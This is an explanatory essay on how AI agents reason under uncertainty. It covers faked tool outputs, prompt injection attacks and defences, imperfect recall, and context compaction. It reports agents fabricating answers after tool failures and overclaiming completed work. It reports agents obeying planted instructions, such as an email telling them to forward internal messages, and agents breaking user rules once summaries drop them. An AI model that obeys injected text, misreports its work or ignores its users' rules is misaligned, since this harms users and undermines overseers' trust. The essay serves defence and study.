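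This reward is a form of information gain. It works here because the only goal is to identify the number, and no candidate matters more than another. In the backup example, it would reward the log check that halves the agent's doubt but changes nothing. It also requires counting the remaining candidates, which is easy for a hundred numbers but not for everything a user might want. Nath and colleagues had good results in a second task, where an agent builds a structure from three partial descriptions, but the main reward there was progress on the structure.

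Asking good questions and stopping at the right time also seem to need separate training. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trains the same model in different ways. When the model learned only from pairs of better and worse questions, it covered more of what was needed but stopped too early. When it learned only from examples where it should ask instead of stopping, it almost never stopped. Training on both preserved most of the gain in coverage, and the model kept asking while work remained, but it was slower to stop when the work was done.

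### Letting a planner weigh the model's guesses

In *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests what might be true, and a separate planner chooses the actions of a simulated kitchen robot that gets instructions such as "prepare the kitchen for a party".

GPT-4.1 first lists sets of objects the person might want, then where each object should go, then where any object out of sight might be now. It attaches a confidence score to each guess about what the person wants and where hidden objects are. A complete hypothesis combines these guesses, for example that the person wants biscuits on the table and that the biscuits are in the far cupboard, and its weight is the product of their scores. When the robot opens a cupboard, a Bayes filter removes every hypothesis that conflicts with the contents. If less than 30% of the weight remains, the program prompts GPT-4.1 for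 new hypotheses. The planner then chooses an action by simulating the remaining hypotheses, much as POMCP does.

The planner shouldn't just act on the most likely guess, because a less likely one may take much less effort to check. Suppose the biscuits are in the far cupboard with probability 0.6 and in a drawer beside the robot with probability 0.4. Opening either takes 5 units of effort, and crossing the kitchen takes 27. Finding the biscuits takes an expected 5 + 0.6 × 32 = 24.2 units if the robot tries the drawer first, and 32 + 0.4 × 32 = 44.8 units if it tries the cupboard first.

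The researchers tested the system on 300 tasks in five kitchens with up to 29 closed cupboards, drawers and other spaces. It succeeded more often than every rival at each level of difficulty and used the fewest tokens. Agents that prompted GPT-4.1 for each action succeeded in fewer than 20% of tasks with three or more target objects, and in about 40% when the prompt described the task in more detail. A rival that called the language model during its search ran out of time on every task.

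In tests with parts of the system removed or changed, results were worst without the planner, when GPT-4.1 saw the weighted hypotheses but chose the actions itself. Planning on only the likeliest hypothesis also did much worse than the full system. Results were even worse than that when GPT-4.1 wrote all its hypotheses in a single reply instead of step by step. Tang and colleagues blame invented details in those hypotheses. A planner that weighs several bad guesses can therefore do worse than one that uses a single better guess.

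The filter also can't remove every bad hypothesis, because it checks hypotheses only against what the robot sees. If GPT-4.1 outputs the hypothesis that the party needs cups when the host wants plates, finding cups in a drawer won't reveal the mistake. GPT-4.1 may revise the goal after a failed attempt, but the robot has no action for asking the host.

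## Allowing for tool outputs that may be wrong or planted

In a made-up example, an agent requests a test report on a software build, and the report shows a pass. A sound build passes with probability 0.98 and a broken one with probability 0.05, so one pass favors "sound" by 0.98 / 0.05, or 19.6 to 1. This is the *likelihood ratio*, like the 17 to 3 for each report in the tiger problem. If test runs err independently, two passes favor "sound" by 384 to 1.

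But one broken build in ten may come with a faked report that shows a pass every time the agent requests it. A broken build then shows a pass with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, so one pass favors "sound" by only 6.8 to 1.

| Passes in a row | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a permanent fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 384 | 9.39 |
| 3 | 7,530 | 9.40 |
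| 10 | About 8 trillion | 8.2 |

The ratio peaks at about 9.4 because a fake passes every time. It then falls with each further pass, because even a sound build should fail about one run in fifty. After 114 straight passes, the evidence favors neither side.

As with the two kinds of fault in the release task, the remedy is a finer hidden state. Here it includes a variable k for the source, "genuine" or "faked", which stays the same from one reading to the next:

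P(o₁, …, oₙ | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) P(o₁ | s, k) … P(oₙ | s, k)

The readings are independent only once k is known. After two passes, the faked case accounts for 98% of the remaining probability that the build is broken, so the agent should stop rerunning the tests and check where the report comes from. A failure is still strong evidence of a broken build, because these fakes never show one. It favors "broken" by 43 to 1, compared with 47.5 to 1 if no reports are faked.

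A second, separate source helps more than repetition, even if it is much less accurate. Suppose the agent installs the build on a clean machine and tries a few basic functions. A sound build passes this check with probability 0.9 and a broken one with probability 0.4. A pass multiplies the ratio by only 2.25, but that raises it from 6.8 to 15, which no number of reruns could do. A second test service as good as the first, with an independent 10% chance of a fake, would raise it from 6.8 to 46. The two sources must not share a cause of error, so two dashboards that read the same log file count as one source.

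Overestimating the chance of a fake also does harm. If the agent put that chance at 50%, one pass would favor "sound" by less than 2 to 1, and the agent would hold back many good builds. Anthropic's models apparently explained away good evidence this way when they treated a real network as a simulation.

### Stale and truncated outputs

A stale report describes an earlier state. If there is a 10% chance that the test service returns yesterday's report, and yesterday's build passed with probability 0.9, one pass favors "sound" by 7.2 to 1. This weakens the evidence almost as much as the possible fake does, even though nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Requesting the report again may return the same stored copy. Including a build number in the report would solve the problem if the agent compares it with the build it is about to release.

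An agent that sees only part of a tool output can miss a failure. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes agent tests in which the scaffold cut every tool output to 2,000 characters. If a broken build fails one test, and the failure is equally likely to appear anywhere in the log, an agent that sees only the first 40% of the log has a 60% chance of missing it. A clean excerpt is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely from a sound build as from a broken one. The agent learns nothing more by rereading the excerpt, but it can find out whether the test failed by reading the rest of the log.

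### When the sender wants something

So far the error rates have been fixed. A person who writes a report to influence the agent can change them.

For example, a contractor might earn a fee of 100 for each build the agent releases and know which builds are sound. Half of the builds are sound, and the agent releases a build only if it is at least 90% sure that the build is sound. If the contractor reports a pass for every sound build and for one in nine broken ones, a reported pass is right 90% of the time, and the agent should release. But the contractor can then earn more by reporting a pass for the rest of the broken builds too. Every build then comes with a pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent should hold them all.

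In the model, the probability of a message given the state is now the sender's policy, which depends on how the agent responds to messages. An error rate measured on last year's reports may become inaccurate once the agent starts acting on such reports. The agent can run the tests itself, or its operator can make lying unprofitable. If an audit catches half of all false reports, a penalty above 200 for each one caught outweighs the fee on average.

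### Prompt injection

An attacker can also try to change the agent's goal. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. A user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, and if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it.

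In a POMDP, a tool output can change the agent's belief but not its reward function. A language model lacks this protection because it receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool outputs as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to, and it can fail to do so.

An agent should judge each instruction it observes by how well the text indicates what the user wants. It can't ignore every instruction in its observations, because the user's own message is also an observation. A user who types "forward these messages" almost certainly wants them forwarded. But an attacker's email contains those words whether or not the user wants this, so reading them there should barely change the agent's belief about what the user wants.

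### How often attacks succeed

Reflection AI's researchers planted the same message, posing as the user, in tool outputs read by eleven open-weight models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's goal. On two sets of tasks, the success rate ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% and 45.4% for Inkling 1T. The rates for Reflection AI's own model, Beam, were 3.1% and 3.6%. Nemotron 3 Ultra also had a low rate, but it completed few tasks even without an attack, which accounts for part of its apparent resistance.

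Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 mostly older or smaller models on 40 long command-line tasks. They hid instructions in places such as files, settings and program output. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test were only slightly more resistant (correlation of −0.28). No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so an operator who looks for refusals will miss nearly all the attacks.

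The best results are much lower. On a set of 1,804 attacks collected from public contests, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts has a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. That chance was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

A fixed set of attacks resembles a source with a fixed error rate, but a real attacker can adapt to what works. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests, so the company trained another model to find new attacks. Anthropic ran a test on 40 coding scenarios using an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. The attacker had already trained on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, and it got 200 attempts at each. A separate test used 110 browser tasks and attacks first developed against an older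 Claude model.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: successful attempts | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Coding: scenarios with at least one success | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Browser: successful attempts | 2.64% | 0% |
| Browser: scenarios with at least one success | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic considers the coding test much more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, since real attackers risk detection with each attempt and don't normally know the exact setup. Still, the safeguards in that test protected only two more scenarios, even though they cut successful attempts by more than three quarters. A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

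The coding figures also describe a whole product rather than a single model. A separate filter for cybersecurity risks redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test without added safeguards, every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter did not choose requests at random, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two models.

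### Separating data from instructions

The easiest defence to add is a paragraph in the prompt. Reflection AI's version states that tool outputs are data and that only the user's request shows what the user wants. With this paragraph, the success rate of the fixed attack on Inkling 1T fell from 43.4% to 1.1% on one set of tasks and from 45.4% to 4.6% on the other. For GPT-OSS-120B on the second set, the rate fell only from 38.6% to 11.6%.

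The paragraph changed the share of ordinary tasks completed by between −5.2 and +6.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The two sets had only 97 and 60 tasks, so those extremes represent five fewer tasks completed and four more, and any real drop in completion is hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers didn't test the paragraph against attackers who adapt to it.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar benefit on a subset of especially successful attacks. Stronger instructions in the prompt cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models lost more usefulness than others. Filters designed to detect unsafe chat messages left the rate at about 44%.

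Anthropic's added safeguards work outside the model. Before the model acts on tool results, detectors check them for planted instructions. In the browser test, a second program also blocked potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack had to get past both.

A scaffold can also enforce the separation itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews systems that label each piece of text with its source and level of trust, then check those labels before allowing an action. One such system, FIDES, can store a sensitive tool output in a variable, which the agent can pass to another tool without reading the contents. Another, RTBAS, blocked every targeted attack in a standard set of tests, though slightly fewer tasks were completed.

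The scaffold has to attach the source labels to tool outputs, because an attacker can write a false label into the text. In one study, a check relied on source information inside tool outputs, and a single planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each output to the tool call that produced it fixed this weakness.

Labels can also make an agent less useful. If a summary combines thirty trusted messages with one untrusted web page and takes the label of the least trusted source, the agent can no longer act on any of it. Summarizing trusted and untrusted content separately avoids this. The scaffold should also store the user's rules outside the summaries, in case planted text causes a rule to be left out. Labeling is harder when a user asks the agent to "do what my accountant's email asks", because the email is then a legitimate source of instructions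 and someone has to decide how far that permission extends.

### Reports of success without evidence

Tools can mislead an agent even without an attacker. A *silent failure* occurs when a tool call appears to work but doesn't return what the agent needs. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) attributes these failures to the whole chain from agent to tool, since any part of it can drop a qualifier. For example, a scientific database may return a result for the wrong organism. If the program between the database and the agent removes the organism's name, the agent can't detect the mistake.

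Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied what an agent tells the user after a tool fails. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return the same unusable output on every try. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave an unsupported answer or invented a reason for not answering.

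That rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool signaled the failure. When the tool returned an error, the model gave no false reports. When the tool returned "ok" but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the model's reports were false. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values, 18.6% for stale ones and 3.5% for truncated outputs, where the value was visibly missing.

The overall rate fell to 0.87% when a sentence added to the prompt required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering. Sethi and colleagues think this worked because it gave the model a named alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

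Agents also claim more than their successful tool calls support. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In Anthropic's automated audit, the model behind Fable 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than earlier Claude models did.

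One remedy is to require the agent to back each claim with something it observed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) does this in an evaluation where the tools fail in known ways, so a grader can compare every claim in the final report with what the agent observed. For example, if the test runner crashed, the agent has no grounds for writing that the tests pass.

An operator can apply the same check to real work, using the scaffold's log instead of the agent's account of what it did:

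| Claim | Observation to demand |
|---|---|
| "The tests pass" | Output from a completed test run, later than the last change to the code |
| "I reviewed all 40 files" | A logged read of each file, with nothing cut off |
| "The update is live" | A status reading from after the release |

A program can check the second claim by comparing two lists of files. Other claims are harder to check because a real observation may support only part of them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it classified, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent had to give database tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for some existing tables, the code stopped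 before ensuring that the indexes were there. A reviewer reading the log would see that both tests passed, but would also have to check which tables the tests covered.

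## Modelling an agent that forgets

At step 12, a user tells the release agent not to touch the billing service. By step 180, compaction has dropped the instruction. The agent's next prompt could also have come from a session in which the user never mentioned billing, so the agent can't treat the two cases differently, however well it reasons.

In game theory, an *information set* is a group of decision points that a player cannot tell apart. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) represents a decision problem as a tree in which each path from the root is one way events could unfold. For each point where the agent must choose, the paper lists the information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it has taken. The agent has *perfect recall* if all the points in each information set have the same list. Such an agent always knows its own past, though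 it may not know the hidden state. A POMDP agent that keeps its full history has perfect recall. An agent has *imperfect recall* if some information set contains points with different lists. The release agent has imperfect recall because it cannot tell apart two possible pasts, only one of which contains the billing instruction.

*Absentmindedness* is a form of imperfect recall in which the agent can pass through the same information set twice in one run. For example, an agent might upload a file, lose the record of the upload and then face the same prompt again. A step counter in the prompt rules this out because it makes every prompt in a run different. The counter doesn't restore perfect recall, since an agent that knows it is at step 180 may still not know what happened at step 12.

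### The absentminded driver

The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both. At each exit, the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one.

Both exits belong to one information set, so the driver can't plan to do one thing at the first and another at the second. The only thing to choose is p, the probability of driving on at any exit. Always leaving pays 0 and always driving on pays 1. In general, the expected payoff is

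4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomizing helps because the only way to earn 4 is to act differently at two exits that look alike.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that an agent with perfect recall never needs to randomize. They give an example of a system that does need to randomize, a program that recommends content on many phones that can't contact each other during the day. If the program follows a fixed rule, every user sees the same content and the developer learns very little from the day's results.

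Suppose the driver has settled on p = 2/3 and arrives at an exit. Every trip includes the first exit, and two trips in three include the second. The first exit therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of the driver's decisions and the second for 2/5. The driver can use these shares as the probabilities of being at each exit.

| Choice at this exit only | If it is the first exit (3/5) | If it is the second exit (2/5) | Expected payoff |
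|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Drive on | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The 2 in the table is the value of reaching the second exit and following the plan there: 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1. Both choices are worth 1.6, so the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan once.

Suppose instead that the driver keeps the beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5 but picks a new p for this exit and any later one. The expected payoff is then 3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p), which peaks at p = 1/3 with a value of 1.8. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to abandon the plan. But a driver who reasons this way at every exit uses p = 1/3 for the whole trip and earns only 1 on average. Piccione and Rubinstein saw an inconsistency between what the driver plans and what the driver wants to do at the exit.

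In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the reasoning differs between the two stages but that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver controls only the choice at that exit and should take the choice at the other one as given. The second calculation breaks this rule by changing the choice at both exits while keeping beliefs that assume the old behavior. With the correct calculation, the decision that is best when planning is also best at the exit, as *The Forgetful Passenger* restates the result.

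An agent could face the same problem during a database migration if it should stop at the second of two checkpoints that look alike and the scaffold compacts its record between them. Choosing at random whether to stop, with the best probability, would give it an expected payoff of 4/3. A one-line note that it has passed the first checkpoint would raise that to 4.

Even an unreliable note helps. Suppose the note survives compaction with probability q, and the agent stops whenever it sees the note. If it continues with probability p when it sees no note, its expected payoff is 4p − 3(1 − q)p². Once q reaches 1/3, the agent should always continue when it sees no note, which gives an expected payoff of 1 + 3q. With a note that survives half the time, the expected payoff is 2.5, nearly twice that of the best random plan. Someone building a scaffold will usually help the agent more by improving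 its memory than by working out how it should act without memory.

### Best plans and stable plans

A plan is *ex ante optimal* if no other plan has a higher expected payoff before the task begins. Being a *causal-decision-theory equilibrium*, or CDT equilibrium, is a weaker condition. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes and holds everything else fixed. A plan is a CDT equilibrium if the agent can never gain by departing from it once while following it at every other point, including other visits to the same information set. The driver's p = 2/3 meets both conditions.

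Every ex ante optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium, but a CDT equilibrium can be a poor plan. Suppose an agent writes dates such as 03/04 to a file at step 3. At step 200, after a compaction, it has to read them without remembering whether it put the day or the month first. It earns 2 points if it writes and reads the dates day-first, 1 point if it does both month-first, and 0 if the two don't match. Using month-first at both steps is an equilibrium because changing either step alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0, even though changing both would raise it to 2. Training that adjusts one choice at a time could leave an agent stuck in the month-first equilibrium.

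With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows moderately with the size of the tree. This doesn't contradict the PSPACE result for POMDPs, because the tree lists every history separately and can be vastly larger than the POMDP that generates it. With imperfect recall, finding the best plan is NP-hard even relative to the size of the tree. It is therefore at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for trees three moves deep with a single information set. It is also NP-hard for some agents that are never absentminded, so a step counter would not make it easy.

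CDT equilibria are easier to find. The expected payoff is always a polynomial in the plan's probabilities, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². The same paper proves that the equilibria are exactly the points where no small shift in these probabilities raises the payoff to first order. For the driver, the slope is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. A computer can search for these points by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in a direction that raises the payoff.

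The 2026 paper compares ways of doing this on 61 problems. Some are randomly generated trees, and some involve an agent that can't remember whether it has already faced a test. Others resemble Battleship, except that the player remembers hits and forgets misses. These Battleship-like problems represent cases such as a medical system that searches for blood donors and must delete what it learns about unsuitable candidates.

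Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished 17 of the 61 problems within the time limit. Gradient descent, the basic uphill method, converged on 44 of them. The researchers also adapted *regret matching*, a method from programs that play poker. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current plan, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. One variant resets negative totals to zero. If it starts at p = 0.5 on the driver's problem, the next values of p are 1, 0.2, 0.656 and 0.664, the last of which is close to 2/3.

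This variant converged on 55 problems and matched the best plan found by any method on 43, compared with 27 for gradient descent. A more refined gradient method, AMSGrad, converged on 60, but it used the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune. None of the fast methods guarantees a good plan. On one random problem with about 24,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time but had found a plan worth 0.72, while the others typically reached 0.68 at most.

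These methods need the whole tree in memory, so they can't be used for an agent that edits code or searches the web. However, the builder of such an agent's scaffold decides what compaction keeps, and therefore which situations the agent can tell apart.

### How compaction removes a rule

A scaffold could write a new summary from the full record for every question, but that would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding session with a record of 800,000 tokens. With Claude Fable 5, writing a fresh 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for every question. Most scaffolds therefore summarize once, continue from the summary and later summarize that summary.

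In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how this affects whether agents follow rules. Each test session begins with a rule, for example that the agent may email only people inside the company. After a series of routine tasks, the user asks for something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request contains everything the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. A program then checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule. Chen ran 1,323 sessions with seven models, nine rules and several conditions, four of which appear here.

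| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The user never gave the rule | 47% |
| The rule is in the full record | 0% |
| After one compaction | 30% |
| After one compaction, with the rule put back | 0% |

The rate after compaction varied widely, from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

The violations came from summaries that left out the rule. Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained it. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary left it out. These figures include sessions with text planted to influence the summary, but the pattern was the same in 81 ordinary sessions that Chen checked with three judges. In those, the agent broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where the summary kept it and in 40% of the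 other 63.

A further test with GLM-5.1 rules out the explanation that the agent overlooks rules in long prompts. The model never broke the rule when given an uncompacted record of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary written to omit the rule, and 0% of the time when the rule was added to the same summary.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure in the next table is the share of 15 sessions in which the acting model broke the rule.

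| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summarizer affected the violation rate more than the choice of acting model did. Averaged over the acting models, violations ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summarizers, they ranged from 29% with Claude acting to 55% with DeepSeek acting. GLM had seemed immune, but it broke the rule in about half the sessions when it worked from another model's summary. An operator who tests an agent and then switches to a cheaper summarizer is therefore running an untested system.

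Compaction mostly weakened rules that the models had not already learned to follow in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages. They rose by only 6 points for safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, because the models had learned in training to refuse requests that break those rules. A test that uses only obviously harmful requests will therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

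The effect also depended on where the rule was. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it arrived in a tool output. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many scaffolds never compact.

Chen's compaction was deliberately harsh. As the limit on the summary's length fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. A scaffold that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules at each compaction. But an agent may go through many compactions in a session, and in Chen's tests the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

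The problem also appeared in widely used software. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 sessions. One strategy in Chen's tests never lost a rule, because it always kept the oldest message. That protects a rule stated at the start, as in these tests, but not one the user adds later.

### What an agent should infer from silence

When a summary mentions no rule, there may have been none, or the summarizer may have dropped it. Suppose 40% of sessions like this one include a rule against emailing outsiders, and summaries keep such rules as rarely as in Chen's check with three judges, 18 times in 81. The probability that there was a rule, given a summary without one, is

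0.4 × 0.78 / (0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6) = 0.34.

If the summary doesn't mention a rule against sending the email, the probability that one exists falls only from 0.40 to 0.34. If sending the email is worth 1 point when the company allows it and −10 when the company forbids it, the agent should send it only if that probability is below 1 in 11. Because 0.34 is well above that threshold, the agent should check with the user or reread the company's policy first. The agents in Chen's tests often treated a missing rule as permission, perhaps because the prompt included nothing about how much a summary may leave out.

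### Why task scores hide the loss

Benchmark scores may not show any of this. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three long benchmarks, which involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs from scratch and training small language models. The researchers used one scaffold and set it to compact the context at lengths ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. OpenAI's models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest setting, and most models averaged two or fewer at the highest.

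The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex is an older model with a 400,000-token window, and its scores on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted early. On the training benchmark, scores varied too much between runs to tell whether compacting early had an effect.

Meanwhile, the summaries left out more and more of the benchmark's rules. The program-building benchmark has three rules against cheating: the agent may not copy the original program, use the internet or build its version around the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65. The models were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex still left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76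 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

The first compaction seems especially risky. After ten compactions, 36% of the rules were left, but only about 3% would have been left if each one had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first. Differences between models may explain part of this gap, since Opus 4.6 kept most rules throughout. The average for late summaries also includes only the models that compacted often enough to reach that point, so it doesn't describe how any single model declines.

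Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent's progress stays on disk, so after a compaction it can reread its own code and notes and carry on. The rules appear only once, in the opening message. In POMDP terms, the agent can repeat its observation of the files at any time, but not its observation of the rules. The researchers also suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules.

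Records of real coding sessions fit this explanation. In 44 sessions, the researchers identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements for features, which often leave traces in the code, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, such as "Don't touch the billing service."

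The study doesn't show that the missing rules led to cheating. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to include that rule in its summary. The evidence of cause and effect comes from Chen's experiments, which used short, artificial sessions. Both studies used models that are at least a generation old. If the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 reflects a trend, newer models may write safer summaries.

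The share of user constraints that summaries keep also differs greatly between tests. Shah and Kathrotia cite one set of tests in which summaries kept only 17% on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. A developer can't assume either figure applies to a different scaffold.

### How much a summary can hold

Some losses from compaction are unavoidable. Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game in which the agent must write its summary before it learns the next question. In one version, the agent can only select items from the record, as when a scaffold deletes old tool outputs. In the other, it can write any text up to a fixed length.

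They prove that the second version is equivalent to *one-way communication*, a problem computer scientists have studied for decades. In this problem, Alice sees the record and sends Bob a single message, which he must use to answer a question she hasn't seen. The shortest summary that keeps the error below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. Any known lower limit on the length of Alice's message therefore also applies to the summary, however capable the summarizer is.

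For example, suppose an agent has listed the 200 outside packages that a program uses, out of about a million that exist. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with security flaws and asks whether the program uses any of them. The user's list could consist of any single package, so the agent's summary has to identify all 200 exactly. This takes about 2,750 bits because there are so many possible sets of 200. Listing them with a 20-bit number for each package takes 4,000 bits, so even a perfect summarizer could save only about a third of the space.

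An agent that can write new text can need less memory than one that can only keep or delete items. Suppose the record may contain any of 1,024 items, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent must later say exactly which ones it contained. An agent that can write new text can record a 1 or a 0 for each possible item, using 1,024 bits. An agent that can only keep or delete items may need up to 10,240 bits. With n possible items, it needs up to log₂ n times as many bits.

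Actual summaries can be much worse than the best the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, compacted it with Anthropic's compaction service and asked whether particular addresses had been on the list. They said in the summary prompt that these questions would follow. The model wrote summaries of about 1,800 characters that described the kinds of address on the list, and its answers were wrong 51% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, would be wrong about a third of the time at the same size. With the full list in its context, the model was wrong 2% of the time. This was one service and one artificial task, but an agent that needs exact answers from a long list should keep the list in a file.

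*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) gives a lower limit on the probability of a wrong answer. If all possible answers are equally likely, specifying one takes H bits, and the memory holds only B bits, that probability is at least (H − B − 1)/H. For an order number that takes 20 bits and a memory with room for 5, the limit is 14/20, or 70%. It applies to a memory that the agent cannot add to later. Colaco and Lahjouji therefore favor memories that can retrieve what they dropped, and predict that errors will grow faster than the number of times the agent summarizes.

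Summarizers drop rules because nothing in the current task requires them and nothing indicates that a forbidden request is coming. Limited space is not the cause, since the rules in Chen's tests average about 47 tokens and fit easily into most summaries. A larger context window would only postpone the loss, but a scaffold can prevent it by reserving a few dozen tokens for the rule.

### Keeping what exists only in the context

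A developer can start by listing what the agent has learned in a typical session and asking where else each piece of information exists. In the release task, the list might look like this:

| What the agent knows | Where else it exists | What the scaffold should do |
|---|---|---|
| The code changes so far | Files on disk | Name the files in the summary |
| "Don't touch the billing service" | Nowhere | Store the exact words outside the summary |
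| The user's permission to release to blue | Nowhere | Store it with its date and any conditions |
| The test that failed at step 12 | The test log, if the scaffold saves it | Record where the log is |
| Which server is live | The status page | Reread the page before releasing |

The scaffold should store anything marked "nowhere" separately and put it back into the prompt, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. It cut violations to 0% for all seven models without making the agents too cautious. With the rule put back, they completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, compared with 90% when they had the full record.

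Saving the whole record to a file is not a substitute. Salle and colleagues tried this and told the agent where to find the file, but task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on the research papers. They did not measure whether the file helped agents follow the rules. An agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to search the record for it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a rule. Shah and Kathrotia recommend extracting rules from the user's messages before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that planted text can't alter the list. After each compaction, a model can check whether the summary still contains every rule, and a simple program can block the summary if one is missing. This won't capture expectations that the user never stated.

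The scaffold also needs a way to update stored rules. If the user lifts the ban on billing changes at step 150, the scaffold must update its copy, or the agent will keep refusing legitimate work. Updates must come through a channel that outsiders can't write to. When Chen planted a fake operator message canceling the stored rules, the violation rate rose from 0% to 17%. It was still 10% after Chen added a warning that nothing in the conversation could override the rules.

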